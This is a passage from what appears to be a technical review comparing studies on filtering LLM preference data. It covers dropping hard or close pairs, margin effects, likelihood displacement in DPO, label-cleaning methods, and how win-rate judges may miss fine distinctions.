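| Test | Mistral 7B: all pairs | Mistral 7B: easiest half | Llama 3 8B: all pairs | Llama 3 8B: easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
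| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate rises by 16 points for Mistral and 10 for Llama. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO win rates from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may explain some of the gain.

Accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K fell sharply for Mistral and slightly for the other two models, from 82.8% to 80.4% for Qwen 2.5 and from 44.4% to 43.7% for Gemma 2. Gao and colleagues say Mistral's accuracy fell so much because many of the difficult pairs involve mathematics and because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test's scoring did not accept. When they kept the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50%, Mistral's accuracy recovered to 28.6%, so the extra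 tenth of the data was useful in a way that the win rates did not measure.

### Are the difficult pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in the smaller dataset. Mistral's performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause.

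The result of reversing every label makes it unlikely that most of the hard labels were wrong, but a minority could still have been wrong and harmful. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, reversing them all would correct that quarter and corrupt the other three quarters. On a close pair, where people are split almost evenly, the reversed label is also about as noisy as the original.

The researchers got better evidence from a more selective test, in which they used a separate reward model to choose which UltraFeedback labels to reverse, then trained on the full corrected dataset. This raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama, much smaller gains than from dropping the hardest half. Unless the reward model missed most of the errors, wrong labels explain only a small part of the gain from dropping those pairs.

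Their own explanation is that hard pairs exceed what a small model can learn. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of the smaller dataset, starting with the easiest pairs, and fitted a curve to the win rates. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one, so the larger model could use about half of the pairs that were best left out for the smaller one. If the trend continues, much larger models would gain little from dropping hard pairs, but three models from one family, trained on one small dataset, aren't enough to establish that.

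### Pairs with a known margin

A high loss can mean that a pair is close or that its label is wrong. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by treating a reward model as an oracle, whose scores count as the true quality of each response. They defined difficulty by the gap between the oracle's scores for the two responses, so a hard pair in their study is a close pair.

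Models trained on easier pairs consistently performed better than models trained on harder ones, across reward modelling, DPO and GRPO. The advantage was largest for small base models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

This result is the best evidence that a developer can drop close pairs without harm. It covers both steps of the usual method, training a reward model and optimizing a policy, and is hard to attribute to mislabelled pairs. Lin and colleagues' margin filter also improved the policy, though they estimated margins with an ordinary reward model.

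Results from oracle selection are limited evidence about consistency filters, because an oracle selects pairs by their true margin, while a consistency filter uses the margin a judge perceives, including any bias towards length or style. Average performance can also stay level if a model gets worse on close comparisons and better on obvious ones.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found the same pattern without an oracle. They defined each pair's margin as the difference between the ratings a language model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by margin, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. The win rate fell as the margins narrowed. The samples were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

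### Why DPO has trouble with close pairs

Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely. In the earlier DPO example, the preferred response gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 3. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had lost 2 and the rejected one had lost 7. The preferred response would then be about a seventh as likely as before, and the lost probability would go to responses outside the pair, which may be worse than both.

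The risk is greatest when the two responses share much of their wording, because an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Near-duplicates are therefore riskier than trade-offs, in which the responses differ a lot but are about equally good overall. A separately trained reward model doesn't have this problem, since it learns scores rather than the probability of writing a response.

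To avoid displacement, Pang and colleagues trained on the easy pairs with DPO and then on the 7,387 closest pairs with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the preferred response and leaves out the rejected one. They call this MixDPO. The table compares it with ordinary DPO and with Gao and colleagues' method of dropping the hardest half. All three started from Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4.1 judged the results.

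| Test | DPO on all pairs | Hardest half dropped | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.94 | 5.82 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but worst on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, it beat ordinary DPO on all four scores, though by only 0.2 points on Arena-Hard. Compared with stopping training after the easy pairs, adding the supervised stage raised the length-corrected win rate and left the uncorrected one roughly unchanged.

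The method was sensitive to how many pairs went into the supervised stage. When the researchers raised the threshold so that about half of the dataset counted as close, the uncorrected win rate fell to 2.6%, compared with 10.2% for the model before any preference training.

These results show that the preferred responses in close pairs are good examples to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the comparison with the rejected response, so the results don't show that the model learned the fine distinction between the two. A useful control would be to train on the rejected responses instead, which should work almost as well if the pairs really are close.

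### Moderate margins

The studies so far suggest that wider margins are better, but a consistency filter with many framings can leave mostly pairs with the widest margins. Two experiments compared pairs with very wide margins to pairs with moderate ones.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 17 open models and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score each from 0 to 9. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model separately on equal amounts of pairs with score gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of at least 4. Training on gaps of 2 or 3 gave the highest average over six benchmarks, 1.3 points above gaps of 1 and 5.4 above gaps of at least 4. The closest pairs therefore did about 4 points better than the widest. On Arena-Hard, the moderate pairs were only 0.2 points ahead of the closest but 11.8 ahead of the widest.

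This may be because a wide gap requires a low-scoring rejected response. On a scale that ends at 9, a gap of 4 means that the rejected response scored 5 or less, so the model learns to avoid poor answers. He and colleagues also tested quality separately by varying the score of the preferred response while keeping the mix of gaps the same. Training on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less. This difference is much larger than the one between close and moderate gaps, and it fits the evidence from rubrics that comparisons between great responses are especially useful.

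The team also sorted prompts by how much the scores of different models' responses varied. Low-variation prompts gave better results than high-variation ones, by up to 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. When the team added its recommendations one at a time, moderate gaps raised the average by 0.5 points, high-scoring responses by 1.4 and low-variation prompts by 1.1. A filter that removes close pairs will tend to remove prompts that all the models answer about equally well, which He and colleagues recommend keeping.

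Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied pairs sampled from the model being trained. They tested 21 kinds of pair, defined by where each response's reward score fell in the distribution of scores for its prompt. Across four models, training worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the average. Close pairs did poorly. The usual practice of pairing the best response with the worst also did poorly when the developer drew many samples.

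The more responses a developer samples, the worse the worst one tends to be. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of four responses is on average 1.0 standard deviation below the mean, the worst of 30 is 2.0 below and the worst of 100 is 2.5 below. The problem therefore arises with large samples, and a developer who samples four responses, as the LLM-jp-4 team did, is unlikely to choose a rejected response that is too poor by this standard.

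### Dropping the easy pairs during training

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, removed easy pairs instead of close ones. Their method first computes the average log-probability per word fragment for each response. The margin M is the preferred response's average minus the rejected one's, and the loss is

max(0, γ − M)

where γ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.4, a pair with averages of −1.0 and −1.3 has a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.1, so the model keeps learning from it. If the rejected response's average falls to −1.5, the margin becomes 0.5, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect unless its margin shrinks again.

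In one run with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs above the cut-off rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of 467, so the model learned from only about half of the data in the later part of training. It still reached a length-corrected win rate of 57.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.2% for DPO and 55.6% for SimPO, a related method that uses the same margin with a smooth loss. Across four settings, the lead over SimPO ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a lead of this size in a single setting could be due to chance, but SimPO scored lower in all four.

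Performance peaked at an intermediate cut-off. If the cut-off is low, the model stops learning from most pairs too early. With a high cut-off, it keeps widening the margins of pairs it already ranks correctly, and Wu and colleagues found that its answers eventually get worse. Ordinary preference losses always reward a wider margin, which is also why reward models trained on consistent labels become overconfident. A cut-off removes that incentive without deleting any pairs.

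Early in training, the pairs below the cut-off include obvious comparisons that the model hasn't learned yet, so they are not all close in quality. The experiment shows that a model can stop learning from pairs it has mastered, but it doesn't show that close pairs are the most valuable.

### Removing disputed labels

Agreement filters are meant to remove wrong labels, but they also remove close pairs, because a second judge is more likely to disagree with the label on those. If the label and the second verdict are independent and equally reliable, they match as often as an unbiased judge's two verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. An agreement filter should therefore shift the mix of margins about as much as an order-swap filter does.

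Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They applied each to four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data, and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for six of the methods and for the uncleaned data. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
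|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label in the same cases | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six reject the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse the label in the same cases | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
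| Remove the smallest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. GPT-4o rated the answers of models trained on the cleaned data as better than or equal to those of models trained on the uncleaned data on 65% to 77% of prompts. This measure overstates the benefit of cleaning because it counts ties in favour of the cleaned data. Two equally good models that tie on 20% of prompts would each score 60%. With 200 prompts per comparison, chance can also move the figure by six or seven points.

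On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs whose labels all six reward models reject cut the score by about half, while removing every pair whose label a majority rejects raised it by a third. This is puzzling because the majority rule also removes the unanimously rejected pairs, whose labels should be the most likely to be wrong. Label quality alone can't easily explain such swings, so some of the differences in the table may reflect variation between training runs.

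Yeh and Li read examples of pairs from Anthropic HH that GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed about removing. In most of them, the two responses were similar in quality. When both responses suggested something harmful, GPT-4o had to pick one and kept the pair about half the time, while the six reward models tended to split, which made removal more likely. Training on either harmful response would do damage, so part of the benefit of removing these close pairs probably came from removing bad responses. A filter on the quality of the preferred response could remove those pairs and keep close pairs of good answers.

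The last row of the table shows a margin filter. Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on each dataset, then removed the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the smallest average gap, counting gaps that contradicted the label as negative. They conclude that removing 20% to 30% works best, but the average score rose above that of the uncleaned data in only 6 of the 16 cases. On UltraFeedback, the average score fell further with each additional 10% removed.

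Yeh and Li's finding that removing pairs works better than reversing their labels seems to contradict *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where adding back pairs with reversed labels gave the best results. Reward model accuracy could explain the difference. In the Skywork project, people agreed with 92% of the labels reversed using the best reward models, but only about 60% of those reversed using older public models. If Yeh and Li's public reward models were about as unreliable as those older ones, about four in ten of the reversed labels were wrong, and removing the pairs was safer.

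### Which topics the filter removes

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a single reward model to check the labels in five public DPO datasets. In four of them, its rankings matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. Mismatches were rarer in the fifth, which contained programming tasks, where missing features or syntax errors make the better response easier to identify.

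The team built a new dataset from the five original datasets by keeping pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label, the prompt was well written and the preferred response scored well. The new dataset was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and gave six of eight models a higher average score. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 65.6% on a programming test and from 80.4% to 79.4% in following instructions.

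The filters had changed the mix of topics. The researchers reported that the share of requests for information was 20 percentage points lower than in TuluDPO, and the share of reasoning tasks was 13 points lower. They added back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs and 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, accepting prompts of only average quality for the 3,000. The final dataset beat TuluDPO on all eight models by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average, and it also did better on both tests where scores had fallen.

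This is evidence for a combination of filters, since Djuhera and colleagues report that no single filter was enough. The new dataset also drew on four sources besides TuluDPO, which may have helped. The side effect is still relevant to consistency filtering, which removes more pairs on topics where verdicts flip more often. A developer may then mistake the effect of losing a topic for the effect of losing close pairs.

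### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "hard". The table shows how six studies measured difficulty and whether a wrong label can make a pair look hard under each measure.

| Study | What makes a pair hard | Can a wrong label do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | high DPO loss in models that had not seen it | yes |
| Qi and colleagues | small or negative implicit reward gap | yes |
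| Wu and colleagues | margin below a cut-off in the model being trained | yes |
| Pang and colleagues | small gap between a language model's ratings | only if the ratings are wrong |
| He and colleagues | small gap between a language model's scores | only if the scores are wrong |
| Wibisono and colleagues | small gap between an oracle's scores | no |

A pair can have a high loss because it is close or because its label is wrong. If a model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. If the label contradicts the model's preference by a margin of 2, the loss is 2.13. Dropping the pairs with the highest loss therefore removes contradicted labels first, then close pairs. A study that ranks pairs by loss can't show on its own which of these two kinds of pair was harmful.

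The sharpest conflict is between the results of Gao and colleagues and those of Qi and colleagues. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(implicit gap), so the pairs with the smallest gaps have the highest loss. Gao and colleagues improved their models by dropping such pairs, while Qi and colleagues found that training on a tenth of the data made up of them worked better than training on a random tenth. Gao and colleagues, however, compared half of the data with all of it, while Qi and colleagues compared subsets of equal size. Qi and colleagues also used one model's gaps to choose data for other models, and a pair that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a smaller model. But they found that different models learn pairs in a similar order, so these differences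 probably explain only part of the conflict.

He and colleagues seem to contradict Pang and colleagues too, since wide gaps did worst in one study and best in the other. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating gap below 1, so the widest third, which is Pang and colleagues' easy group, probably includes many with gaps of 2 or 3. If the two rating scales are comparable, He and colleagues would call many of those pairs moderate.

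Difficulty can also refer to the prompt rather than the pair. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that GRPO gained most from the hardest examples, judged by how well the base model did over several attempts. If a model solves a problem every time, all its responses get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A hard problem can still produce a pair with an obvious winner, when one answer is right and the other wrong, so this result is compatible with Wibisono and colleagues' finding that GRPO works better with wide reward gaps.

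Model size explains some of the remaining variation. Gao et al. and Wibisono et al. both found that smaller models benefit more from easy data, and nearly all of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The training method also matters, because likelihood displacement is specific to DPO and similar methods. A close pair that harms a DPO-trained model could still improve a separate reward model.

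### What win rates can miss

If the judge can't make fine distinctions, a win rate is a poor test of them and favours models trained on easy pairs. Feng and colleagues' judges often reversed their verdicts when one capable model had written all the answers. On AlpacaEval, a model might gain almost nothing from becoming slightly better at choosing between two good answers, but it would gain a lot from learning to avoid obvious faults.

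In Pang and colleagues' comparison, dropping the hardest half raised the uncorrected win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but slightly lowered the length-corrected one, which suggests that longer answers produced most of the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, but they measured a clear improvement even after correcting for length. The two studies also used different judges and different baseline DPO models. When Pang and colleagues applied the method to an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, its length-corrected win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. The benefit of dropping hard pairs therefore depends on the setup.

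The judge that evaluates a model may also share the preferences used to select its training data. GPT-4 provided the ratings in UltraFeedback, and models from the same family judged many of the win rates. GPT-4's preferences are clearest in pairs with wide rating gaps, so training on those pairs may teach a model what such judges rate highly. All four of Gao and colleagues' models did worse on GSM8K, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, after the hard pairs were removed.

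An experiment on consistency filtering would need a test set of unfiltered close pairs, each judged by several people. A developer could train one reward model on the pairs whose verdict stays the same when the responses are swapped, another on a random sample of the unfiltered pairs of the same size, and a third on the filtered pairs, weighted to restore the original mix of margins and topics. Suppose the first model did worse than the second on the close pairs. If the third matched the second, the missing close pairs would be the likely cause. If the third did no better than the first, the more one-sided labels would be a better explanation.
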